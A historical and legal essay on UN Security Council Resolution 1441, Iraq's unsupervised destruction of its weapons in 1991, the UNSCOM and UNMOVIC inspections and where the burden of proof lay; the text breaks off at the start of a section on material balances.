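# UN Security Council Resolution 1441 and the demand that Iraq prove its own disarmament

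## Iraq's weapons, the 1991 ceasefire and the secret destruction

In Resolution 1441, adopted on 8 November 2002, the United Nations Security Council demanded that Iraq show it had disarmed. The Council found Iraq in material breach of earlier resolutions (a violation serious enough to release others from their side of an arrangement) and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had to submit a new written declaration of its weapons, materials, sites and programmes, and let inspectors check it anywhere in the country. Iraq submitted the declaration in December, but most of it repeated old information. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded.

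By then Iraq had very little left to declare. It had destroyed most of its hidden weapons more than eleven years earlier, in 1991, and the teams that searched the country after the invasion found only a small number of old chemical munitions. Yet Iraq could not convince the inspectors that the weapons were gone, because it had destroyed them in secret, without the international supervision the Council required, and had kept few records. The Council had also placed the burden of proof on Iraq, so any gaps in the evidence counted against it. A similar difficulty could arise under any agreement that requires states to show that something did not happen, such as a ban on certain kinds of AI training under which states had to show that none had taken place.

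Most public knowledge of the destruction comes from two groups of investigators. UN inspectors worked in Iraq from 1991 to 1998 and again from November 2002 to March 2003. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (ISG), a US-led team, searched the country and questioned captured officials. Its findings appeared in 2004 in the Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI (Director of Central Intelligence), better known as the Duelfer report after the adviser, Charles Duelfer.

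### The weapons Iraq had in 1991

Iraq built up its chemical arsenal during its 1980–1988 war with Iran, and in 1984 became the first state to use a nerve agent on the battlefield. By the end of the war it had used more than 100,000 chemical munitions against Iranian forces and its own Kurdish population, according to the Special Advisor to the DCI. The main plant, the Al Muthanna State Establishment north-west of Baghdad, worked on mustard agent, which burns the skin and lungs, and on the nerve agents tabun, sarin and VX. By 1991 Iraq held thousands of chemical rockets, shells and bombs and hundreds of tons of bulk agent. It also had 50 chemical warheads for the Al Husayn, a Scud missile that Iraqi engineers had modified to fly about 650 kilometres.

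The biological programme was smaller, and only a handful of leaders knew of it. *Biological Warfare*, the volume of the Duelfer report on that programme, describes more than 100 aerial bombs and 25 Al Husayn warheads that Iraqi staff had filled with anthrax spores, botulinum toxin and aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce. Thousands more litres of agent were in storage tanks. The staff had filled the weapons in a rush before the Gulf War of January 1991 and kept no record of how many warheads received each agent, so some of the evidence that inspectors later asked for had never existed. Iraq was also trying to enrich uranium for a nuclear weapon but had not yet built one.

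Saddam Hussein valued these weapons because he believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian ground offensives and that missile attacks on Tehran had broken Iran's will to fight. *Regime Strategic Intent*, the Duelfer report's volume on the leadership, records that he also believed these weapons had deterred the US-led coalition from marching on Baghdad in 1991.

### Resolution 687 and the inspection bodies

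Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later the Security Council imposed comprehensive trade and financial sanctions. A coalition drove Iraqi forces out in early 1991. Fighting stopped on 28 February, and on 3 April the Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose binding measures, including sanctions and military force, in response to threats to international peace.

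Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up all its chemical and biological weapons and every ballistic missile with a range over 150 kilometres, which were to be destroyed or removed "under international supervision". The ban also covered stocks of agent, components, and research and production facilities. Separate provisions covered the nuclear programme. UNSCOM (1999) described a three-step system in which Iraq would disclose everything, inspectors would verify the disclosure, and the banned items would then be destroyed under their supervision. Iraq had 15 days to make its first declaration.

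The sequence helped Iraq as well as the inspectors, because counting and identifying weapons before destroying them creates a record that both sides can rely on later. If a state destroys the weapons alone, someone has to reconstruct the count from whatever remains.

Iraq also had a strong economic incentive to finish disarming. The Council tied Iraq's right to resume oil exports to its disarmament, and the end of the wider sanctions depended in turn on that step. Saddam at first underestimated this pressure. He expected the sanctions to last no more than three years, according to *Regime Strategic Intent*, and many other Iraqis doubted they would be so comprehensive.

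The UN set up a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), to carry out the chemical, biological and missile inspections. The Council gave the nuclear inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already inspected nuclear sites in many countries. According to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq’s proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), no international system of on-site inspection existed in 1991 for any of UNSCOM's three fields. The treaty banning biological weapons had no inspection provisions, and governments were still negotiating the one that would ban chemical weapons. UNSCOM borrowed what it could from IAEA practice, from UN missions that had investigated chemical attacks during the Iran-Iraq war, and from trial inspections that some governments had held.

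The inspectors had unusually wide legal powers. In May 1991 Iraq and the UN agreed in an exchange of letters that inspectors could go to any location without notice, copy records, interview staff, take samples and photograph sites from the air. The IAEA conducted its first inspection that month, and UNSCOM followed in June. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which Hans Blix led during the inspections of 2002 and 2003.

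### The decision to declare only part

Iraq's leaders had decided how to respond to Resolution 687 before the first inspector arrived. In the week after the Council passed it, Amir al-Sa'adi called a meeting of the managers of the missile, chemical, nuclear and biological programmes. Al-Sa'adi was the senior deputy at the Military Industrialization Commission, the state body that ran the arms industry. The managers brought inventories of their weapons, bulk agents, raw materials and machinery, and recommendations on what to declare and what to hide. Iraq therefore had most of what it needed in April 1991 to make a reasonably full declaration.

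The group wrote a paper setting out Iraq's options, which al-Sa'adi later described to the ISG. Iraq could declare everything and cooperate actively. It could declare its sites and weapons but discuss work still under development, such as the nuclear programme, only when inspectors asked about it. It could hide everything, since the coalition had claimed to have destroyed it all in the war. A fourth option may have been to submit a declaration of a few lines and leave the UN to explain what more it wanted. One or two of the options included secretly destroying the biological programme.

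Al-Sa'adi sent the paper to Husayn Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the minister in charge of military industry. Kamil took elements from several options. Iraq declared some of its missiles and chemical weapons and said nothing about its biological and nuclear weapons programmes. On 18 April the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, wrote to the UN Secretary-General and denied that Iraq had any biological weapons programme. Saddam's part in the decision is unclear, though the ISG judged that he was probably involved.

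The officials the ISG questioned gave different explanations for the choice. One participant in the April meeting said Kamil thought a full declaration would embarrass Iraq and attract scrutiny. Others cited fear of Iran, Israel or the United States, and Aziz thought Kamil wanted to keep the weapons for future use. Most officials also expected the inspectors to stay for only a couple of months, so hiding the weapons for a short time would have looked like a manageable risk.

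Iraq had dispersed the undeclared weapons around the country before the war. *Biological Warfare* lists 15 biological warheads in a canal embankment north-west of Baghdad and another ten in a disused railway tunnel to the north-east. Bombs lay at an airfield in western Iraq and at Al Aziziyah, a bombing range south-east of the capital.

### The 48-hour order

The plan lasted less than three months. In late June 1991 David Kay led an IAEA team to sites at Abu Ghraib and Fallujah, where Iraqi personnel blocked the inspectors and fired warning shots over their heads. The team still obtained photographs and videotape showing that Iraq was hiding uranium enrichment equipment. The incident caused an international uproar and, several senior officials told the ISG, some panic in Baghdad. Some officials feared that the United States would go back to war. Saddam appointed a high-level committee under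 Aziz to deal with the inspections.

At the end of June Amir Rashid, another senior figure in the military industry, telephoned Mahmud Bilal, the scientist who had headed the effort to load chemical and biological agents into weapons. Rashid ordered him to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. When Bilal answered that this was impossible, Rashid told him to use the resources of the air force and the missile force. Bilal gathered his colleagues from Al Muthanna, went to the hiding places and began destroying the munitions.

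That is Bilal's account, and the volumes of the Duelfer report differ on where the order started. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam gave it to Kamil in July, but according to one passage in the chemical volume, he gave it to Bilal. The two versions may describe different links in one chain of command.

The crews had to make the biological weapons safe before blowing them up. At Al Aziziyah they treated the contents of the bombs with formalin and potassium permanganate, or with bleach if the bomb held aflatoxin, and then destroyed the casings with explosives. Staff from Al Hakam, the main biological production plant, treated the missile warheads where they lay. The crews then took the warheads to Nibai, in the desert north-west of Baghdad, and blew them up.

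The chemical work was just as improvised. By Bilal's account, the crews mixed 157 tons of one VX ingredient into the soil near Fallujah, and UNSCOM later found evidence of about that amount. Al Muthanna gave some other ingredients to civilian factories as solvents. Everyone forgot about ten tons of a mustard gas ingredient in Samarra, and the crews burned it a month after the rest. Iraq did most of the chemical destruction in July and finished by the end of the year.

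The fate of the bulk biological agent is harder to follow because the accounts in *Biological Warfare* differ on dates, amounts and places. Al Hakam staff treated some of the anthrax with chemicals, left it in a septic tank and later dumped it on open ground near the plant. Others disposed of agent at Radwaniyah, within sight of one of Saddam's main palaces. Iraq never declared the Radwaniyah disposal to the UN. Those involved told the ISG that they had been too frightened to tell the regime, and that changing the story would only have complicated matters with the inspectors. Unidentified personnel apparently drove several tanks of botulinum toxin around Baghdad on a truck until September or October 1991, although Iraq told the UN that it had destroyed that material in July.

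### The records Iraq destroyed and the records it kept

According to Rihab Taha, who ran the work on bacterial agents, Kamil gave a separate oral order in early May 1991 to the head of the centre that housed the biological programme. He wanted the agents destroyed, along with all documents on their research, development and production. Another passage of *Biological Warfare* dates the order to the summer. Taha said she collected the papers, kept a few, and destroyed or buried the rest. She also had the scientists sign a document that forbade them, under threat of execution, to speak to UN inspectors about producing biological agents.

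Iraq kept some of its weapons papers, however. Kamil also had documents from the various weapons programmes collected and hidden so that work could resume after the inspectors left. Officers of the Special Republican Guard kept these "know-how" documents in safe houses in Baghdad and on a farm outside it. By contrast, Iraq made very few records of what had happened to the weapons it already had.

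Iraq gave its own explanation in a letter to the Security Council on 17 November 1997, quoted in an UNSCOM briefing published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). The Iraqi government wrote that it had carried out the destruction "entirely unrecorded" because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". This is hard to accept as a reading of Resolution 687, since Iraq had agreed to destroy its weapons under supervision. It is more believable as a description of what officials were thinking in July 1991. They were destroying weapons whose existence Iraq had concealed, and a record would have been evidence of the concealment.

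The phrase "entirely unrecorded" was also an exaggeration. Iraq later gave UNSCOM supporting documents on the destruction of 527 chemical bombs and of its hidden chemical and biological warheads. These documents covered only part of what Iraq said it had destroyed.

### The 1992 admission and the evidence that survived

In March 1992 Iraq admitted to UNSCOM that it had kept back missiles and chemical weapons in 1991, and claimed to have destroyed them that summer. It hid its biological weapons programme for another three years. The UNSCOM briefing lists what Iraq first declared alongside what it had retained. Its figures also cover biological weapons, so they must include later admissions.

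| Item | Declared | Retained |
|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Conventional missile warheads | 18 | 83 |
| Chemical and biological missile warheads | 30 | 45 |
| Non-operational launchers | 5 | 9 |
| Biological weapons | None | All |

Iraq had thus held back about two-thirds of its operational missile force, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons. This was most of the arsenal, so the inspectors could not treat the secret destruction as a minor gap in an otherwise sound declaration.

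Inspectors had three kinds of evidence to work with, the first of which was physical. UNSCOM dug up the sites and recovered remnants of between 43 and 45 of the 45 missile warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed, a good result given that crews had blown them up and buried them in the desert. Other sites yielded much less. For about 500 bombs of one type, the explosions had left too little to count. Even with better digging, fragments can show only that Iraq destroyed at least a certain number of weapons, not how many it had to begin with. In 2004, the ISG wrote that it could not be sure Iraq had ever had only 45 of the warheads to hide.

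Written records from the time were rare and not very reliable. One was the log of the officer in charge of the Al Aziziyah range. A man who took part in the destruction told the ISG that the crews had destroyed three tanks of anthrax there, but the log listed only two, and he concluded that one tank must still exist. But Bilal said Iraq had found parts of a third tank when it excavated the site in early 2003. He also told the ISG that Iraq's official figure for the biological bombs destroyed at the range came from an officer's diary and was too high.

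The remaining evidence was the memory of the people who had carried out the destruction. They had worked hurriedly at scattered sites, and many later lied to UNSCOM or told it half-truths.

Iraq then made this evidence less useful. After its March 1992 admission, Iraq planted pieces of destroyed weapons at some of the destruction sites and moved or removed others, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies text. Iraq also gave some false dates. It produced a document stating that 15 special warheads (those for chemical or biological agents) had reached Nibai at 10 p.m. on 8 July 1991 and that crews had destroyed them the next day. UNSCOM found no warheads or signs of destruction in aerial photographs from 9 July.

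Iraq also changed its account of when it destroyed a group of missile launchers. Iraqi officials showed UNSCOM's experts where crews had supposedly destroyed them in July 1991, but photographs from that time showed no such activity. Iraq then said the destruction took place in October 1991. Until August 1997, it had coached its witnesses to support the July date.

UNSCOM acknowledged that other parts of the Iraqi account were correct, but inspectors could no longer take any of it on trust. Once they knew that Iraq had planted fragments at one site, they had to consider the same possibility at the next, even where the fragments were genuine. UNSCOM complained in 1999 that it had been forced to do more forensic work than anyone had intended when the system was set up.

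### From the 1995 documents to the return of inspectors

Iraq's imports exposed its biological weapons programme. In early 1995 inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence that it had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria, than its small civilian biotechnology industry could use. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax spores and botulinum toxin in bulk, and on 4 August it submitted what it called a full and final account.

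Five days later Husayn Kamil fled to Jordan, and Iraq soon declared its new account void. Iraqi officials blamed Kamil for the years of concealment, then handed over a large collection of weapons documents that they said he had hidden at his chicken farm. The collection included 12 trunks of papers on chemical weapons but only about 200 items on the biological programme, few for work that had continued, with interruptions, for some 20 years. According to the Washington Institute, Iraq appeared to make a new start in its relations with UNSCOM that autumn. In 1996 inspectors supervised the destruction of the Al Hakam plant.

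The documents helped the inspectors but damaged Iraq's case. UNSCOM concluded from them that Iraq had very substantially misled it for four years, and it had to revise favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Security Council, most of which had relied on taking Iraq's declarations at face value. From then on UNSCOM put much more weight on documents and physical evidence, and it began a thorough investigation of the secret destruction. Iraq therefore faced its most demanding questions about the summer of 1991 at least four years later. UNSCOM also believed that Iraq had handed over only selected categories of documents and was keeping others.

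A letter from the same month suggests that Iraq had few weapons left to hide by then. Husam Amin, the director of the Iraqi agency that dealt with the inspectors, wrote to Saddam's son Qusay listing undeclared matters that Kamil might reveal in Jordan. He described several concealed activities and noted that Iraq had given the UN a false date for destroying its biological weapons, but he did not mention any existing chemical or biological weapons or banned missiles. Amin later acknowledged writing the letter, and the ISG judged it authentic. It is better evidence than most of Iraq's public statements because Amin was warning his own leadership and had little reason to leave out a hidden stockpile.

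Relations between Iraq and the inspectors broke down in 1998. In July inspectors found a document whose figures on Iraq's use of chemical munitions in the 1980s contradicted its declarations. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and kept it. In August Iraq told UNSCOM to show that Iraq still held prohibited items or declare its disarmament complete. UNSCOM refused, arguing that this reversed the Council's system and would lead to serious errors because Iraq controlled access to the most important information. Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections that month and with monitoring at the end of October. The inspectors left in December, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq.

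Iraq kept UNMOVIC's inspectors out until November 2002, so no UN team checked its chemical, biological or missile work for nearly four years. The questions about 1991 remained open, and it was now also unclear what Iraq had made in the meantime. It had developed a new missile, the Al Samud II, which the UN prohibited in February 2003. Iraq's weapons records may also have become less complete. According to *Biological Warfare*, staff of the agency that dealt with the inspectors reportedly received an order in late 2002 to collect all documents that showed discrepancies between the munitions Iraq had produced and those it had used or destroyed. The papers filled 16 boxes and went to the intelligence service, which was to hide or dispose of them.

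### What the Iraq Survey Group concluded

After the war, the ISG concluded that Iraq had destroyed almost all of the hidden weapons. In *Key Findings*, the summary of the Duelfer report, it judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no credible indication that Iraq had made chemical munitions since. It judged that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and it found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scud-type missiles after that year. Iraq also appeared to have destroyed its hidden biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and had probably destroyed the remaining bulk agent. But the ISG believed that Saddam intended to rebuild his weapons capability once sanctions ended. Its account of the destruction relied heavily on Bilal, and it called this reliance a weakness in its analysis. Many of the officials it interviewed had previously lied to UNSCOM.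 Poor security had limited its excavations, and it estimated that its experts had reviewed at most about a tenth of Iraq's munitions. It expected that a few more weapons from before 1991 might turn up. Even with Iraq under occupation and many senior officials in custody, it could not establish how much biological agent Iraq had produced, put into weapons or destroyed.

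## What Resolution 1441 required Iraq to show

Because so much of the evidence was gone, some doubt would have remained in 2002 whatever Iraq submitted, and much depended on which side that doubt would count against.

A party with the burden of proof must supply the evidence on a disputed question, and loses if the evidence falls short. The duty to produce evidence and the risk of losing can fall on different parties. The duty requires a party to hand over what it has and explain what it knows. The risk matters only if the question is still open once everyone has produced what they can. For example, a court may order a company to open its books, because nobody else has them, and still rule for the company if the books do not settle whether it committed fraud.

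If Iraq had handed over every surviving document on its anthrax, and these had explained where most of it went but not all, Iraq would have met its duty to produce evidence. But if any remaining doubt also counted against Iraq, it would still have failed.

International courts generally require whoever asserts a fact to prove it, but they allow exceptions. In a case that Guinea brought against the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the International Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that Guinea did not have to prove that Congolese officials had skipped the required legal procedures, because officials who follow procedures can normally produce documents to show it. Under the general rule, the United States would have to prove a claim that Iraq has anthrax, while Iraq would have to prove a claim that it destroyed the anthrax it once had. Since both claims are about the same anthrax, which side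 had to prove its case depended largely on how the Security Council framed the question.

### The operative paragraphs

In Resolution 1441, the Security Council framed the issue as whether Iraq had finished disarming. The full text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002). In paragraph 1, the Council decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations, in particular because it had not cooperated with inspectors or completed the steps required by Resolution 687. In paragraph 2, it gave Iraq a "final opportunity to comply" and set up a stronger inspection system to bring disarmament to "full and verified completion".

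Paragraph 3 gave Iraq 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration". The declaration had to cover Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, ballistic missiles and drones, and give the precise location of any weapons, components and stocks of agent. It also had to cover all other chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, including any that Iraq claimed were unrelated to weapons. Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in the declaration "and" failure to comply and cooperate fully would be a further material breach, which would be reported to the Council for assessment.

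Paragraph 5 gave inspectors immediate access to any site, record or vehicle in Iraq, including anything underground. They could interview anyone in private, and could take interviewees and their families out of the country for the interviews. Other paragraphs entitled inspectors to the names of all current and former weapons staff and required Iraq to cooperate "actively", so granting access on request was not enough. In paragraph 11 the Council told Hans Blix of UNMOVIC and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, to report immediately any interference with inspections or any failure to disarm. In paragraph 12 it agreed to meet as soon as it received such a report, and in paragraph 13 it recalled its warnings that Iraq would face "serious consequences" for continued violations.

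The paragraphs of Resolution 1441 together put the burden of proof on Iraq, though the resolution never uses that phrase. Iraq started out in breach, and nobody had to prove that again. It could end the breach only through full and verified completion of disarmament, and it had to provide the declaration, the records and the witnesses. No paragraph required the inspectors or any government to show that Iraq possessed any prohibited weapons. If the inspectors finished their work still in doubt, they could not verify completion, and Iraq stayed in breach.

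To establish a *further* breach, someone had to point to a false statement, an omission or a failure to cooperate, and under the usual rule the accuser would have to prove it. Iraq could therefore fail to prove that it had disarmed without anyone having shown a new violation. The Council did not specify whether a gap in Iraq's evidence only left the existing breach in place or also counted as an omission under paragraph 4.

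UNSCOM had read the earlier resolutions in much the same way. In an April 1998 report, sent to the Council as *Note by the Secretary-General* (United Nations, 1998), it objected to anything that would transfer the "onus of establishing the basic facts" from Iraq to the inspectors. Six weeks before the vote on Resolution 1441, Patrick Clawson of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy urged the Council to put this onus back on Iraq (*Shaping a New UN Draft Resolution on Iraq*, 2002). He saw little point in sending inspectors to search a country larger than California before Iraq had made a credible disclosure.

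### The case for placing the burden on Iraq

Four facts supported this arrangement: Iraq had possessed the weapons, it had a duty to declare them and destroy them under supervision, it had made false declarations, and it controlled the evidence. Iraq had already answered most of this before the Council on 2 June 1998, when Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi (1998) argued in *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq* that their country had done what Resolution 687 asked of it. Mohammed al-Sahaf was the foreign minister, and al-Saadi was the same Amir al-Sa'adi who had drawn up the options paper in April 1991.

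Nobody disputed that Iraq had once had the weapons. Weapons that existed in 1991 would normally still exist unless someone had used or destroyed them, so the Council could reasonably ask for evidence of disposal without first producing new evidence of possession. But by 1998 it already had a lot of evidence of disposal. According to the April 1998 United Nations note, inspectors had supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tons of chemical agent. The Iraqi delegation also quoted an UNSCOM report of June 1995, which found that Iraq no longer had any significant banned capability in the missile and chemical fields. That finding is weak evidence, because Husayn Kamil defected two months later and UNSCOM had to revise its favourable conclusions. A UN panel under Brazil's ambassador, Celso Amorim, provides better evidence. It knew all about the hidden documents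 when it reported in March 1999, and still concluded that most of Iraq's banned programmes were gone, according to *Development of UK Strategy and Options, September to November 2002*, part of the Iraq Inquiry, the British public inquiry into the war. So although the Council had good reason to ask about weapons that no inspector had seen destroyed, it had little reason to presume that the whole arsenal of 1991 was still there.

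Iraq's duty to destroy its weapons under supervision is a stronger ground for demanding proof. If Iraq had followed the procedure it accepted in 1991, the inspectors would have had their own count of what was destroyed. Iraq chose to destroy the weapons in secret, and a party that prevents others from checking its account has a weak claim to the benefit of the doubt. Its delegation partly conceded this in 1998, when it told the Council that the secret destruction had "created a problem for the inspections" and had harmed Iraq.

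It is less clear what this duty could still require years later, since nobody can supervise the destruction of a bomb that no longer exists. In an April 1998 report, UNSCOM insisted that declaration, verification and supervised destruction were a single, indivisible process. Taken literally, this meant that Iraq could never finish. In practice, UNSCOM accepted substitutes for supervised destruction, and in the same report it credited Iraq with accounting for the imported missiles and launchers it had destroyed on its own. But the Council never specified which substitutes were acceptable.

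Iraq's false declarations were a reason to demand evidence as well as assurances. Clawson wrote that Iraq had submitted as many as nine "full, final, and complete" disclosures, none of them true. The Iraqi delegation replied that some of these were drafts, which UNSCOM had encouraged it to send in for comment. That weakens the count of nine but does not excuse four years of denying a biological weapons programme. The delegation also said that since the summer of 1991 Iraq had hidden only information about past biological weapons, and no actual weapons. The ISG's later findings suggest this was mostly true. In 1998, though, the Council had little more than Iraq's word for it, and in March of that year UNSCOM had found documents showing that Iraq was still hiding missile papers in 1993.

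Finally, Iraq controlled the sites, the staff and the archives. The Iraqi delegation answered that it could not hand over papers that no longer existed, and that for the biological programme it had offered its staff's recollections instead. It also complained that UNSCOM claimed to have evidence against Iraq but would not share it, so Iraq had to defend itself against unknown allegations. The delegation pointed out that even a criminal court would let the accused see the evidence. Some of the evidence was also outside Iraq. UNSCOM reported in April 1998 that some governments, including members of the Council, had left its requests for information unanswered for years, although it knew they had the material. Much of the information it wanted concerned foreign companies' sales to Iraq.

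These objections are weak against the duty to produce evidence, because Iraq knew far more about its own weapons than anyone else did and had itself destroyed many of the missing records. They are stronger against making Iraq bear the risk of losing, because once the surviving evidence runs out, control of it no longer helps. The best argument for placing that risk on Iraq as well is that if doubt worked in Iraq's favour, any state could escape a demand to disarm by burning its files. But a state that has already burned them may see no way to satisfy the inspectors and so have little reason to cooperate. Doubt also harmed people who had no say in the matter. Sanctions had by then lasted almost eight years, and as Al-Sahaf and colleagues reminded the Council, 22 million Iraqis were living under them.

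### What the negotiators changed

The United States and Britain had first wanted a harsher text. CASI, a British group that campaigned against the sanctions, published a draft that the two governments circulated in late September and early October 2002 but never formally tabled.

| Subject | Early US-UK draft | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's starting position | In material breach | In material breach, with a final opportunity to comply |
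| Declaration | "Acceptable", accurate, full and complete | Accurate, full and complete |
| Timing | Within 30 days and before inspections began | Within 30 days, with no link to the start of inspections |
| Result of a further breach | Member states may use "all necessary means" | The matter goes to the Council for assessment |
| Inspection teams | Permanent Council members may ask to join any team | UNMOVIC and the IAEA choose their own teams |

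The word "acceptable" would have allowed governments to reject a declaration without identifying anything false or missing in it. Without that word, the test was at least about facts. The change to the consequences of a breach mattered more. Under the draft, an omission could itself have authorised war, with no provision for the Council to meet first. France and Russia thought this set the threshold for military action too low, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002). France circulated its own text, under which inspectors would report any "serious failure" by Iraq and the Council would then decide what to do. A legal commentary, *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441 (2002)* (2018), notes that the French draft did not use the term "material breach". The final resolution kept that American term and adopted the French procedure, but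 left out the French word "serious", which would have excluded trivial omissions.

The "final opportunity" was also a late addition. British officials wanted what the Iraq Inquiry calls a "firebreak" between the finding that Iraq was already in breach and the rest of the resolution, so that nobody could treat the finding alone as grounds for war. The inquiry concluded that such compromises left deliberate ambiguities, including over how much non-compliance would be a material breach.

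Some negotiators doubted that a declaration was a sensible test. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, told the US national security adviser in September that demanding one could be "very dangerous". He expected Saddam to respond with a huge, detailed document that would divide the Council and buy time. Iraq's declaration in December did run to more than 12,000 pages. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's ambassador to the UN, told the other permanent members that 30 days was unrealistic for a declaration that also covered civilian chemical and biological programmes, and that this mattered because omissions could trigger a material breach. The resolution kept both the deadline and the scope.

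### Whether an incomplete declaration was enough

In paragraph 4, the word "and", which was already in the early draft, joins false statements or omissions to a failure to comply and cooperate. This wording leaves unclear whether an incomplete declaration would be a further breach by itself or only if Iraq also failed to cooperate.

Within about a month, American officials gave opposite answers on whether a false statement or omission in Iraq's declaration would by itself be a material breach. Shortly before the vote, John Negroponte, the US ambassador to the UN, told the other permanent members that an omission "on its own would not constitute a material breach", according to a British report of the meeting that the Iraq Inquiry published. His British counterpart, Jeremy Greenstock, had suggested dropping paragraph 4 and mentioning false statements in paragraph 11 instead. On 7 December,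 the day Iraq submitted its declaration, the Justice Department lawyer John Yoo advised the Vice President's counsel that a false statement or omission would be enough, in *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2002).

Yoo argued that "and" sometimes means "or", and that it had to mean "or" here. If a further breach required both a false declaration and a failure to cooperate, Iraq could submit a truthful declaration, then attack the inspectors or refuse to disarm, without being in further breach, and Yoo argued that the Council could not have intended that. He also cited a UN press release announcing the vote, which referred to "any false statement or omission", and said he had found no sign in the drafting history that any Council member read the paragraph as requiring both.

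Yoo's first argument is sound, but it shows only that a failure to cooperate must be enough by itself, not that an omission must be. A rule that forgave an incomplete document from a government that was otherwise cooperating would not be absurd, and it would be close to what Negroponte had told the other ambassadors in private. The press release is also weak evidence. Yoo treated it as the Council's own statement, but the phrase comes from the United Nations summary of the resolution. The wording in paragraph 4 is "false statements or omissions", with no "any" before it.

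Yoo's conclusion follows more simply from paragraph 3, which required a complete declaration. An incomplete one was already a failure to comply with the resolution, so the same omission could meet both conditions in paragraph 4, whatever "and" meant. On this reading, the harder questions are how large an omission had to be and whether it had to be deliberate, and the resolution specifies neither. Iraq had no production records for much of its biological agent, so even an honest declaration would have had gaps, and the text did not distinguish these from lies.

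The word "material" might have excluded minor gaps, but the Council did not define it, as Dorf (2003) pointed out in *Is Iraq in “Material Breach” of Its Obligations Under the U.N. Resolution?* Straw told the British parliament that the term needed no definition because international lawyers already knew it. In the same session, he replaced "and" with "or" when he paraphrased paragraph 4. The U.S. Department of Justice opinion expressly left open what would count as a false statement or omission.

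### No test for closing an issue

The Council also set no standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence had to be for an Iraqi claim to be accepted. The preamble calls the Council's resolutions "the governing standard of Iraqi compliance", but this covers only what Iraq had to do. It doesn't establish whether, for example, a pile of bomb fragments and two witnesses were enough to show that Iraq had done it. The Council required inspectors to report any failure at once, but it did not require them to certify that Iraq had settled a question, and it did not promise relief from sanctions if Iraq settled them all.

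One of Iraq's main complaints in 1998 had been that the disarmament process had no defined end point. Iraq said it dug up the remains of its missile engines and the number matched its declaration, but UNSCOM then wanted proof that the parts came from operational missiles and not from training or Iraqi-made engines. By Iraq's account, laboratory tests supported it, and UNSCOM turned to warheads, then to propellant and to missile parts made in Iraq. UNSCOM had also named seven outstanding chemical issues in February 1997. Iraq's delegation complained that UNSCOM added two more after the two sides settled five of them.

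Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM at the time, offered only a general test. He told reporters in April 1998 that the investigation would close once Iraq gave "a true and verifiable accounting" (United Nations, 1998). UNSCOM refused to give Iraq a finite list of questions because Iraq might answer all of them and say nothing about matters the inspectors had not discovered. Correct answers to such a list would therefore not show that Iraq's declaration was complete.

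UNSCOM went some way towards providing a list that June, when it gave the Council an informal paper of specific tasks. According to UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the Activities of the Special Commission*, completing the tasks was necessary for a favourable report, but UNSCOM did not promise that it would be sufficient. IPS's *UN Offers 'Road Map' for Future Disarmament* (1998) therefore overstated slightly when it described the paper as a detailed list of what Iraq had to clear up to end the embargo. Iraq rejected the list, which weakens its complaint that nobody would tell it what was left to do.

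The Council came closer to setting a proper test in Resolution 1284 of December 1999, which created UNMOVIC. Within 60 days of starting work in Iraq, UNMOVIC and the IAEA each had to draw up a programme for the Council's approval that included the "key remaining disarmament tasks". What Iraq had to do for each task had to be "clearly defined and precise". According to the Arms Control Association, critics of UNSCOM had argued that Iraq would have little reason to cooperate unless it could "see the light at the end of the tunnel", as China's ambassador put it. If Iraq cooperated for 120 days once a reinforced monitoring system was running, the Council intended to suspend most sanctions for renewable periods of 120 days. Monitoring would continue, which partly met UNSCOM's concern about matters missing from a list of tasks.

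The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* noted that the Council had not defined the resolution's terms "key remaining disarmament tasks" and "cooperated in all respects". Russia, France, China and Malaysia abstained. RFE/RL reported Iraq's objection that it would learn what the tasks were only after it had let the inspectors back in. Iraq did not accept the resolution.

In 2002 the Council left the requirement for defined tasks in force but did not repeat it in Resolution 1441. Inspections resumed on 27 November, so the list of tasks was not due until late January 2003, while Iraq's declaration was due on 8 December. Iraq knew which questions UNSCOM had raised before it left in 1998, but it had to submit its complete account about seven weeks before anyone had to tell it precisely what it still had to show.

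## Weapons unaccounted for and weapons that exist

The inspectors had no defined test for closing an issue, so they relied heavily on material balances. They added up what Iraq had made and imported, subtracted what the evidence showed it had used, lost or destroyed, and questioned Iraq about the difference. UNSCOM called this approach the cornerstone of its verification work on missiles.

Inspectors call weapons "unaccounted for" when the evidence does not explain what happened to them. The weapons may be in a warehouse, crews may have blown them up in 1991, or Iraq may never have made them.

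There were many such gaps by the time of the invasion. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working document dated 6 March, grouped about 100 open questions into 29 "clusters" by subject, such as anthrax or aerial bombs. For each cluster, the inspectors set out Iraq's account, UNSCOM's earlier findings, their own assessment and the steps Iraq could take to resolve the matter.

### How a material balance works

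The calculation is simple:

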